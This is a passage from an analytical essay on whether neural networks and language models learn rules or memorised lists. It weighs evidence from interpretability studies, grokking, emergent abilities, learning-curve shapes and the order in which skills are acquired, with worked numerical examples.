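The error is the right answer minus the machine's answer, η is the learning rate, and x · x′ is the overlap, found by multiplying the two patterns number by number and adding the products. The digits 3 and 5 have an overlap of 15 in the rule machine and 0 in the list machine, so the lesson on 3 changed the answer for 5 only in the rule machine.

Suppose that "drinking coffee" produces the invented pattern (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), "a cup of coffee" produces (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and "a flat tyre" produces (0, 0.9, 0.1). The first pattern's overlap is 1.01 with itself, 0.85 with the other coffee pattern and 0.22 with the tyre pattern. A lesson on "drinking coffee" will therefore change the answer to "a cup of coffee" 84% as much as it changes the answer to "drinking coffee", and the answer to "a flat tyre" 22% as much. Most of the lesson carries over from one coffee phrase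 to the other even though their patterns have no numbers in common, whereas in a look-up table none of it would.

A network like this fits neither the rule account nor the list account, and Evans's all-or-nothing predictions fail for it. Learning and loss instead provide evidence of which cases overlap and by how much. The 22% that reaches the tyre is an example of the general disturbance an investigator has to rule out.

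Schröder also distinguished two questions that Evans had treated as one: whether a rule is psychologically real, and whether it has effects of its own. He suggested that a rule might be real without having such effects. This would be a problem for the argument from loss, because a rule that cannot fail separately leaves no separate pattern of failure. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a similar view, held by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, that a theory of competence correctly describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour although the network doesn't embody the theory, even tacitly. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" account, in which the system has two parts or aspects and one of them does embody the theory. The rogue account makes the bolder prediction that damage might remove the rule-following part and leave the rest working.

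### Budding's reply

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense if one relaxes the condition on syntactic structure and leaves the other two unchanged. Her version requires only that the network place inputs with similar meanings close together, rather than that they share an identical property, because it will tend to process nearby inputs in the same way.

Budding assigns the work to particular parts of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its embedding layer turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Above this layer, attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, alternate with multilayer perceptrons, which consist of ordinary units and process the result. Some researchers think the perceptrons store *key-value pairs*. For example, a pattern representing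 the Eiffel Tower would be a key that calls up a value, a pattern representing properties of the tower such as its location. Budding proposes that these pairs are the common causes Davies was looking for.

Her evidence comes from experiments that rewrote single facts inside GPT-J, an early open model. The edits also changed answers to paraphrases, while most unrelated answers stayed the same. She calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. The edits did not carry over to every paraphrase, and they changed some unrelated answers. One unit may take part in several mechanisms, and one fact may be stored across several layers. Later work also found that edits elsewhere in the network succeed about as often, so the method that located the pairs may have missed the component that matters.

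In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, and the attention layers add the context afterwards, so her description of a word's embedding as containing information about its context needs correcting. The correction partly helps her, because it means that "coffee" starts from an identical pattern in both phrases, which is what Davies had asked for. She still needs the relaxed condition for paraphrases that use different words, and for the later layers, where the patterns have diverged. Closeness alone proves little there, because a network can process two neighbouring patterns quite differently, so the argument has to rely on the editing experiments.

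This evidence also supports a narrower claim than the word "rule" suggests, because it concerns many ways of phrasing one fact. Knowing where the Eiffel Tower stands doesn't help locate the Brandenburg Gate. If a network stores one key-value pair for each landmark, the tower's pair is a common cause behind its answers to every prompt about the tower, but the pairs together are only a list. The rule account is then true across phrasings of a fact, and the list account is true across landmarks. Anyone who claims that a model has learned a rule has to say which cases the rule covers.

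### The clock and the pizza

The rivals so far have been imaginary machines, but researchers have found real ones in small networks trained on modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because counting starts again after twelve. Earlier work had reported that networks solve this task with what is now called the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) found that other networks use a different method, which it named the Pizza algorithm.

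The Clock algorithm turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a twelve-hour face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the point halfway between the two positions and uses its direction from the centre. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees, and doubling that gives 420 again.

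The second method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other on the dial. The midpoint of 4 and 10 is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the midpoint does not distinguish 4 + 10, which gives 2, from 1 + 7, which gives 8. With an odd number of positions, such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but a nearly opposite pair still gives only a faint signal. A network can make up for this by using several circles with the numbers spaced differently on each, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another.

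When Zhong and colleagues varied the networks' width and attention strength, the networks switched sharply between the two algorithms. Many networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel. So different accounts of competence can imply the same answer to every sum, and each can still be true of some network.

Damaging a network should help show whether it is a Pizza or a Clock network. If an experimenter disabled all the circles but one, a Pizza network should go wrong mainly on pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the remaining circle. A Clock network would probably make mistakes too, but they shouldn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. In both cases the network has learned a rule. A network trained on this task could instead have memorised a list of answers, since training can begin with memorisation before a general procedure forms, as *Clustering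 and Alignment* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how fundamental the difference is. It argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result on how remainders identify a number. Between 0 and 14, for example, only 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together pick one out. In a Pizza network from the earlier study, which adds modulo 59, one group's candidates are about four apart, so a neuron in that group that responds strongly to a number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and below it. Relabelling the numbers makes the Pizza neurons look almost identical to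 a simpler kind of neuron.

Both papers can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. Two networks can follow the same algorithm at the higher level but carry out its steps differently at the lower one. The trouble with nearly opposite pairs belongs to the lower level, so predicting the effects of damage requires the distinction between Clock and Pizza, whether or not they count as two algorithms.

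### Looking inside

Engineers can read every weight in a network and record every step of its computation. Evidence from learning and loss may therefore seem necessary only for studying brains, which researchers can't inspect as completely. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to work out from a network's internals which algorithm it runs and where.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's usual tests lead to a single answer. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function of two inputs whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including "A or B, but not both A and B" and "A without B, or B without A". The second simply lists the inputs that give an output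 of 1.

Researchers can look for an explanation of a network by starting from the network itself or from a candidate algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried both on one tiny network. Starting from the network, they looked for *circuits*, parts that still give every right answer when everything else is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logical steps that fit the recorded activity. Starting from an algorithm, they searched for neurons that could be carrying out its steps. To test a match, they replaced part of the network's internal state with the state from a different input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. In all, more than 45,000 explanations of the network passed the tests, and most were incompatible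 with one another.

One neuron can be interpreted in two ways. Suppose its activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one is 1, and 1 when both are 1. An investigator who counts anything above 0.2 as "on" will say it computes "or", while one who sets the threshold at 0.7 will say it computes "and". Both interpretations remain possible as long as the later neurons can be interpreted to match.

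The disagreement is smaller than the number 45,000 suggests. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even when they propose the same algorithm in different places, and the location doesn't affect whether the network has learned a rule or a list. Still, they also found different algorithms that fit equally well, and the problem grew with the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the trend was no longer statistically significant beyond four functions. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which have to do many things with the same weights. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.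 Méloux and colleagues concede that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size has to show that it does.

A preference for simplicity does not solve the problem either, because the simplest explanation is often not unique, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a quite different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic answer that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network does and lets people control it. That may be enough for an engineer, but it abandons the question of which account of the network's competence is correct. The exception is when the two explanations make the same predictions about every possible intervention. Quine's challenge then applies again, and someone has to say what difference remains between them.

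These results count against the claim that looking inside a network makes other evidence unnecessary, but they don't establish that evidence from lost abilities does better. A search for circuits is itself a lesion experiment, carried out as thoroughly as possible, and it left 85 candidates. When circuits are redundant, a single lesion can also fail to reveal a competence. If two circuits can each compute XOR, destroying either one may change nothing, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the destroyed part had no role.

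### Studying the training

A network's training history might narrow the choice. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that a finished model is a snapshot of a training process, and that a science of AI should explain why training produces a behaviour. Such an explanation could apply to every model the process produces, whereas a description of one set of weights may hold only for that model. Naomi Saphra, a co-author, had already argued for this approach in her essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), whose title compares studying only finished models to doing biology without evolution.

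The argument's best example is selective neurons, each of which responds to one class of things, such as pictures of one kind of object. Researchers found that this selectivity harmed performance, and others later found that it was left over from an early stage of training. Somebody who inspected only the finished network could easily have mistaken these neurons for the mechanism, because a person can say what each one does, which made them look like natural units for an explanation. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also guards against mistakes. Some popular interpretability methods give plausible-looking results even on networks whose weights are still random, which can't have learned the structure these methods find.

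Evidence from a model's training history is most convincing when experimenters can change that history. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which an internal structure for syntax appeared suddenly during training, and grammatical ability improved soon after. The researchers then changed when the structure formed and confirmed that it caused the improvement. A single finished model cannot provide this evidence, because the structure and the ability are both already present.

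Timing can also help to identify the same mechanism in different networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked the attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. (A head is one of the parallel units in an attention layer.) He used nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and tested sixteen checkpoints per run. In nearly all cases the heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The layer in which they emerged was less consistent, and varied between seeds even among the smallest models. A claim about when such heads form would therefore hold in another run even if a claim such as "the head in layer 3 does this" failed.

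The average correlation between the developmental curves was 0.99 within one size of model and 0.95 between sizes, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two curves that stay low and then rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Trott also defined the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Similar timing makes it more plausible that two networks share a mechanism, but he accepts that probably only sameness of function is strictly required.

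There are several objections to relying on history. One is the secrecy around the strongest models. Another is that changing the random seed can change the mechanism a network ends up with, as Biderman and colleagues themselves report. They also discuss the objection that networks are too complex for useful theories, and reply that researchers can already predict a model's loss from its size and computing budget. That reply is only partly convincing, because an accurate forecast of the loss does not show whether the model adds by rule or recalls answers from a list.

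A more serious difficulty is that the study of training depends on the tools it is meant to supplement. A researcher who says that a circuit formed at step 1,000 has to recognise it at that step, so the doubts raised by Méloux and colleagues apply to each checkpoint as much as to the final model. Similarly, researchers discovered that the selective neurons did harm before anyone knew their history, which then explained the finding. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists two approaches based on how models change alongside an "ambitious" one that aims at a complete understanding of their mechanisms, without requiring a choice between them. Biderman and Saphra are among its authors too, so this is hardly an independent verdict.

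A series of checkpoints constrains explanations of a network's abilities in a way that the final weights alone don't. Suppose two explanations of a network's arithmetic pass every test on the finished model, and the ability appeared at step 1,000. If the states that one explanation relies on exist by then, but the states that the other relies on form only at step 5,000, the later states cannot have produced the first correct answers. They may produce the answers now, though, just as a reader who first worked out pronunciations by rule might now rely on a memorized table, having forgotten the rules. To find out, an experimenter would have to disable the later states in the finished network and test whether it can still add.

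## What the shape of a learning curve shows

If several responses depend on one state, as Evans supposed, they should all appear together when that state forms. This suggests that a sudden rise in a learning curve means the learner has acquired one rule, while a gradual rise means it has stored cases one at a time. A learner that discovers a rule covering 100 questions can go from no right answers to 100 in a single lesson, whereas one that stores each answer separately needs 100 lessons.

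In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, the psychologists Smith and Ell (2015) discuss experiments in which volunteers learned to sort striped patterns or rectangles into categories that a simple rule distinguished. Accuracy jumped by about 40 percentage points, from near chance to near perfect, between one block of six trials and the next. Smith and Ell thought this pointed to the explicit discovery of a rule, and found that existing models of category learning, which learn by gradient descent, could not reproduce the jump.

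Language models also learn by gradient descent, and the doubling machine with a single weight shows why the inference is risky for them. If we keep training the machine on the digit 3, each step removes 9% of the remaining error in w, so w reaches 1.22 after ten steps and 1.88 after thirty. It rises without a jump, although the machine has nothing to learn except a rule. If we count an answer as right only when it rounds to the correct whole number, the machine gets 1 right from step 15, 2 from step 23, 3 from step 27, and so on up to 9 from step 38. The digits come right one at a time, as the inference would lead us to expect from a list.

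### Grokking

The inference looks strongest in cases of *grokking*, where a network fits its training examples long before it generalises to new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (*Grokking*, 2022) discovered this in small transformers trained to fill in gaps in mathematical tables. One table was for division modulo 97, where answers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The network trained on half of the equations and answered nearly all of these correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 steps and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000.

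A natural interpretation is that the network first stored a list and then found a rule. Its final accuracy is good evidence that it found a rule. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and a network that had memorised half of them and guessed the rest would get only about 48 of the other 4,656 right. But the same accuracy would be equally good evidence of a rule if the network had improved steadily. The rise looks steep on a logarithmic scale of steps, but it took up about nine-tenths of the run.

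The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the networks are trained on. When Power and colleagues gave them more of it, accuracy on the training equations and the rest tended to rise together. When they gave them less, the delay grew quickly. In a task about rearranging five objects, with 25–30% of the table available, withholding each further percentage point added 40–50% to the median time before the network generalised. At that rate, withholding five points would multiply the median by five to eight. For one complicated formula, the networks never generalised within the allotted time, even with 95% of the table, and effectively just memorised the equations they were given. So while accuracy on new equations is still flat, it doesn't show whether a network will find the rule.

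Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. They used this finding to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on mathematical tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found grokking in linear regression, a standard statistical method that uses no neural network. Late generalisation therefore doesn't show that a model has learned any particular kind of rule.

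### Gradual progress beneath the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network had learned when it grokked. Their transformer added numbers modulo 113 and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It had learned the Clock algorithm and used five dials at once, on which adding 1 moves the hand forward by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions. Leaving aside how heavily the network weights each dial, its score for a candidate answer c to the sum a + b is

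score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, so the score is 5. For an answer that is one too large, the cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, so the score is about −2.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of what the network computes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%. When they blocked the directions in the network's activity that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would come from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

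They then used the finished algorithm to look back at earlier checkpoints with two *progress measures*. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the algorithm forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers spread over all the frequencies and should mostly survive this removal, whereas the algorithm should not. Excluded loss therefore rises as the network comes to rely on the algorithm for sums it had memorised. The two measures divide training into three phases, where an epoch is one pass through the training pairs:

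| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network was building the algorithm for about 8,000 epochs while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement came during cleanup, when the network was losing its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to *weight decay*, a common addition to gradient descent that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that large weights fade unless they keep reducing the loss. A rule can need much smaller weights than a list of memorised answers. In the doubling machines, the squares of the weights add up to 4 for the finished rule and 1,140 for the finished list.

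Leftover memorised answers can hide a rule that a network has nearly finished learning. Suppose that, on a new pair, the memorised answers give a wrong answer a score of 3, while the rule's score for the right answer rises steadily from 0 to 5. The network switches to the right answer when the rule's score passes 3, or earlier if the memorised score is shrinking. The inference that the jump in grokking reveals a rule is therefore correct, but the network learned that rule gradually.

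It's less clear how far weight decay explains grokking in general. Nanda and colleagues' networks didn't grok without it or some other restraint on the weights, but Power and colleagues' main example, a network trained on division, grokked without weight decay. They trained that network on small random batches, and the resulting noise may have had a similar effect.

Progress measures are also limited because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive them from the mechanism at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. If the network had used a different rule for a while and then abandoned it, restricted loss would not have shown that rule. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

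### Scores that create jumps

Language models sometimes seem to acquire an ability abruptly as they get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the ability is scored. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce apparent jumps, while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change.

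Suppose that a model has to write a ten-digit answer, that it gets each digit right with probability p regardless of the others, and that only a perfect answer counts. Its score is then p¹⁰:

| Digits right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% | 90.4% |

The improvement from 50% to 80% of digits correct is hard to see in the second row, but going from 80% to 99% adds almost 80 points there. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying score grows smoothly with the logarithm of model size, but the reported ability is 0 below a threshold and 1 above it.

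Researchers can check whether the scoring causes a jump by recording the probability that a model gives to the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used this measure on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese, and found that performance still began to improve only once the model's general prediction loss had fallen below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same time. So the scoring cannot explain every jump. But a continuous measure rules out only a threshold in the scoring. The network may have thresholds of its own, such as one produced by the competition between memorised answers and the algorithm in grokking.

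### Averages that hide jumps

Averaging causes the opposite mistake by making sudden learning look gradual. If ten learners each discover a rule in an instant, the first in lesson 1, the second in lesson 2 and so on, their average score rises by ten points per lesson, exactly like the score of one learner who memorises a tenth of the material each time. Smith and Ell credit the psychologist W. K. Estes with warning in 1956 that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners who jumped from chance to near-perfect accuracy at different times, and the average made learning look continuous.

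Their remedy is the *backward learning curve*, which lines up learners at the point where each first reaches a set standard and keeps to it, then averages their performance. This can exaggerate a jump, because the block just before that point is by definition below the standard. Smith and Ell therefore simulated 676 kinds of learner whose true abilities they had set, and found that the method barely exaggerated jumps as large as those people had shown.

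An individual's learning curve can have several stages rather than a single jump. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) analysed 25,280 curves from people practising four cognitive tasks. A series of smooth stretches fitted the curves better than one smooth curve, and performance often dipped briefly between stretches before surpassing its earlier level. A change of strategy might well produce this pattern.

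A language model's loss averages over many different predictions, so it could hide jumps in the same way. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for them in a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. They first grouped individual output digits by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the digits by position, but not by whether they required a carry. In the best group, 51% of the digits involved a carry, only slightly more than the 45% or so of tens digits that receive one in random sums.

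They then split up the curve for each digit as well. A training step moves the weights in many directions at once, and the resulting change in loss is approximately a sum over those directions:

change in loss ≈ Σ (slope along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

POLCA, the method of Kangaslahti and colleagues, adds a correction for curvature. If movement in one direction lowers the loss by 0.08 and in another raises it by 0.03, the ordinary curve shows only a fall of 0.05, but POLCA records both changes. When they grouped digits by their curves along single directions, the purest group contained 97% carries. This figure somewhat overstates POLCA's advantage over ordinary loss curves, because it is the best result from groupings along many directions, whereas the ordinary curves allowed only one grouping. But a group that was 90% carries also appeared along one of the two most important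 directions.

The evidence that these groups improved suddenly is weaker. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, but even a gradual curve has such a moment. They studied only small models, including one with 40 million weights that was trained on Wikipedia. In that model, their method identified grammatical patterns, such as the use of "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

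### Looking for grokking in pretraining

In most studies of grokking, networks train on the same few examples hundreds or thousands of times, whereas large language models train on most of their text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for delayed generalisation across ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open large language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed low. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it with questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist subjects.

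Scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a lot of text, and it had to memorise more for mathematics and code than for the other subjects. The model did not grok everything at once. Li and colleagues then paired groups of training passages with groups of similar test questions. In four pairs from mathematics, accuracy on the questions rose sharply some time after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later. They call this *local grokking*.

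The leaps are less impressive than they look because Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint from which the model's answers stayed correct. Suppose a model learns nothing and guesses at 1,000 four-option questions at each of ten checkpoints. By luck, it will get about 12 of them wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the last three, so accuracy on this group will go from 0 to 100% in one step. OLMoE was clearly not just guessing, since its overall scores improved. But the steepness of the group curves is not evidence of sudden learning unless someone measures the effect of the grouping, as Smith and Ell did for their own method.

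"Memorised" is also a misleading word here. A model that reads its text only once can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't reached yet, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this comes from interpolating or combining what it learned elsewhere. So a loss that has levelled off doesn't show that the model has stored a list.

Their evidence from inside the model is more useful. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of the many subnetworks, or experts, in each layer. After the loss on a set of passages had settled, the passages' routes through the experts kept growing more alike. The network was still reorganising while its loss stayed flat, much as in circuit formation. Similar routes might mean that the passages share a rule, but the routes don't show what that rule would be.

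### Runs that succeed or fail

Another problem with plots of ability against model size is that each point is a different network, and researchers usually train only one per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results were *bimodal*, meaning they formed one cluster of runs that had learned to handle longer numbers and another of runs that had not.

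For example, suppose that every run scores either 0 or 90%, and that larger models succeed more often:

| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Average score | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Most common score | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily, while the most common score jumps between sizes 2 and 3. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0 to 90%, but the size at which it appears depends on luck. In the addition experiment, the first successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, and success became the most common result only in larger models. A jump in a plot of single runs therefore does not reliably show the smallest network that can learn the task.

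Zhao and colleagues also tested a pretrained model, Qwen2.5, with 500 million weights. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer in 80 ways and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. With 10%, the runs split into a cluster near zero and another at 25% or above, and with more than 20%, all of them reached about 25% or better. Guessing earns 25%, so the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had learned to reply with one of the offered letters. The models may have learned this rule suddenly, but it concerns the format of the exam.

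The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used continuous measures of error, both for addition and for MMLU, so the scoring had not created them. This is some evidence that a network either has certain abilities or lacks them. But the clusters describe only the results at the end of training, and a run that ends in the upper cluster may have got there gradually.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

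A learning curve can show that one change came before another, but not that the first caused the second. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested a causal claim by interfering with training in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, the study of syntax that Biderman and colleagues used as an example. They trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words from the context on both sides. In the sentence "the bird builds ugly nests", "nests" is grammatically linked to "builds" and "ugly". Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in such links, a pattern Chen and colleagues call syntactic attention structure.

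In all three seeds this structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards the model improved at BLiMP, a test in which it has to score a grammatical sentence higher than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. The breaks persisted under continuous measures. However, the structure might not have caused the improvement, because some other change in the network could have produced both.

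Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words)

With a positive λ, gradient descent reduces this attention, and with a negative λ it increases it. The results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds, include GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the researchers fine-tuned each model:

| Syntactic attention | Loss (lower is better) | GLUE | BLiMP |
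|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the structure removed both sudden changes and left the model worse at grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammatical abilities. That seems too strong, because the suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance (0.5) on BLiMP. Suppression also worsened the loss and GLUE scores, so some of the damage may have been general. Promoting the structure did not raise the BLiMP score. The experiment does support the weaker claim that the structure contributes to grammatical ability. Comparing finished models would not have revealed this, since the amount of syntactic attention did not correlate with ability across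 seeds.

This is closer to the common cause Evans wanted than anything the curves alone show. One kind of internal structure helps with many grammatical judgements, and preventing it from forming makes the model worse at them on average. But an average doesn't show which judgements depend on the structure. If those involving distant grammatical links depend on it most, their scores should fall further than the rest.

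When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss dropped sharply at around 6,000 steps, much earlier than usual, as the model adopted another strategy that the ordinary curve had given little sign of. If they lifted the suppression before that point, the usual structure formed sooner and more strongly than in an undisturbed run. After a long suppression, the model had settled on the other strategy, and the usual spike in syntactic attention never came. The models were worst when the suppression was lifted in the middle of the early drop.

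## What the order of acquisition shows

If one ability uses another, a learner should acquire the other first. A reader who pronounces BAK by rule must already know the sound of B. A model that turns "run" into "RUNNING" by forming "running" and then capitalising it must be able to do both steps. The order in which abilities appear might therefore show which ones a model builds out of others and which it learns whole.

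### A shared order in ten models

Developers usually shuffle a model's training text, so they don't choose the order in which it learns skills. Liu and colleagues nevertheless proposed that training follows an *implicit curriculum*, in which skills emerge in an order that is stable across models and simple skills precede the complex ones that combine them. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, giving a plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are *composite* tasks, which chain simple operations together. One is to give the capitalised "-ing" form of a verb, and another is to translate a Spanish word into English and spell the result backwards ("hola" becomes "olleh").

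A task's *emergence time* is the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy passes a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison. For each pair of models, the researchers ranked the tasks by emergence time and calculated Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is

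ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's positions in the two orders. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came first. Changes between capital and small letters followed, then plurals and verb forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder tasks that included many composites.

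Liu and colleagues write that they tracked nine models, but their table of correlations lists ten. The extra one, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, is missing from their description of the method. The average correlation of 0.81 therefore covers pairs drawn from ten models, while their other analyses cover nine. The discrepancy hardly matters, because leaving out the extra model raises the average only to 0.82.

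A more important concern is that some of the agreement may come from tasks the models never learned. The researchers tied all the tasks that a model hadn't learned by the end of the run for last place. Twelve of the composites end with spelling a word backwards, and models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. If two models failed all twelve and learned the other 79 tasks in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.34, because both would put the same twelve tasks last. With 30 shared failures, it would be about 0.69. Nearly all the reported correlations are higher than that, so the models probably share an order among the tasks they learn, but 0.81 likely overstates how similar their orders are.

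### Choosing a threshold

Emergence time depends on the threshold as well as on the learning curve. In this invented example, a model starts learning task A early but improves slowly, and starts learning task B late but improves quickly:

| Training text (billions of tokens) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A | 30% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy on B | 5% | 20% | 45% | 82% | 95% |

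With a threshold of 50%, A emerges at 200 billion tokens and B at 400 billion. With a threshold of 80%, B still emerges at 400 billion but A emerges at 500 billion, so the order reverses even though the curves are the same. With a *relative* threshold of 80% of the model's best score on each task, which is 68% for A and 76% for B, both tasks emerge at 400 billion. Someone could therefore cite the 50% result as evidence that A is a step in B, or the 80% result as evidence against it.

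Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with several definitions of emergence, using nine models:

| Definition of emergence | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best accuracy on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

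They attribute the drop to the relative thresholds. A model whose best score on a task is 10% reaches half of that at 5%, when it can't do the task in any useful sense. They suggest that a fixed threshold marks when the underlying computation starts to work.

This is a fair criticism of relative thresholds, but fixed ones mix up when a model improves at a task with how good it eventually becomes. Two tasks may improve at the same time, but the one that levels off at 85% will pass 80% later than the one that reaches 100%. Models with lower final scores on the same tasks will therefore tend to show similar orders of emergence, even if they don't learn in the same sequence. Much of this similarity disappears when relative thresholds remove the differences in final score. It would help to compare only the tasks that every model eventually masters, because the two kinds of threshold nearly coincide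 for these.

### Composite tasks and their components

The implicit curriculum also implies that a composite task emerges no earlier than its components. Liu and colleagues found this in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, called *weak inversions*, the composite emerged before one of its components, and in the remaining three, called *strong inversions*, it emerged before both. The list of tasks contains only 38 composites, so either some of them provide more than one case or the count of 76 includes tasks missing from the list.

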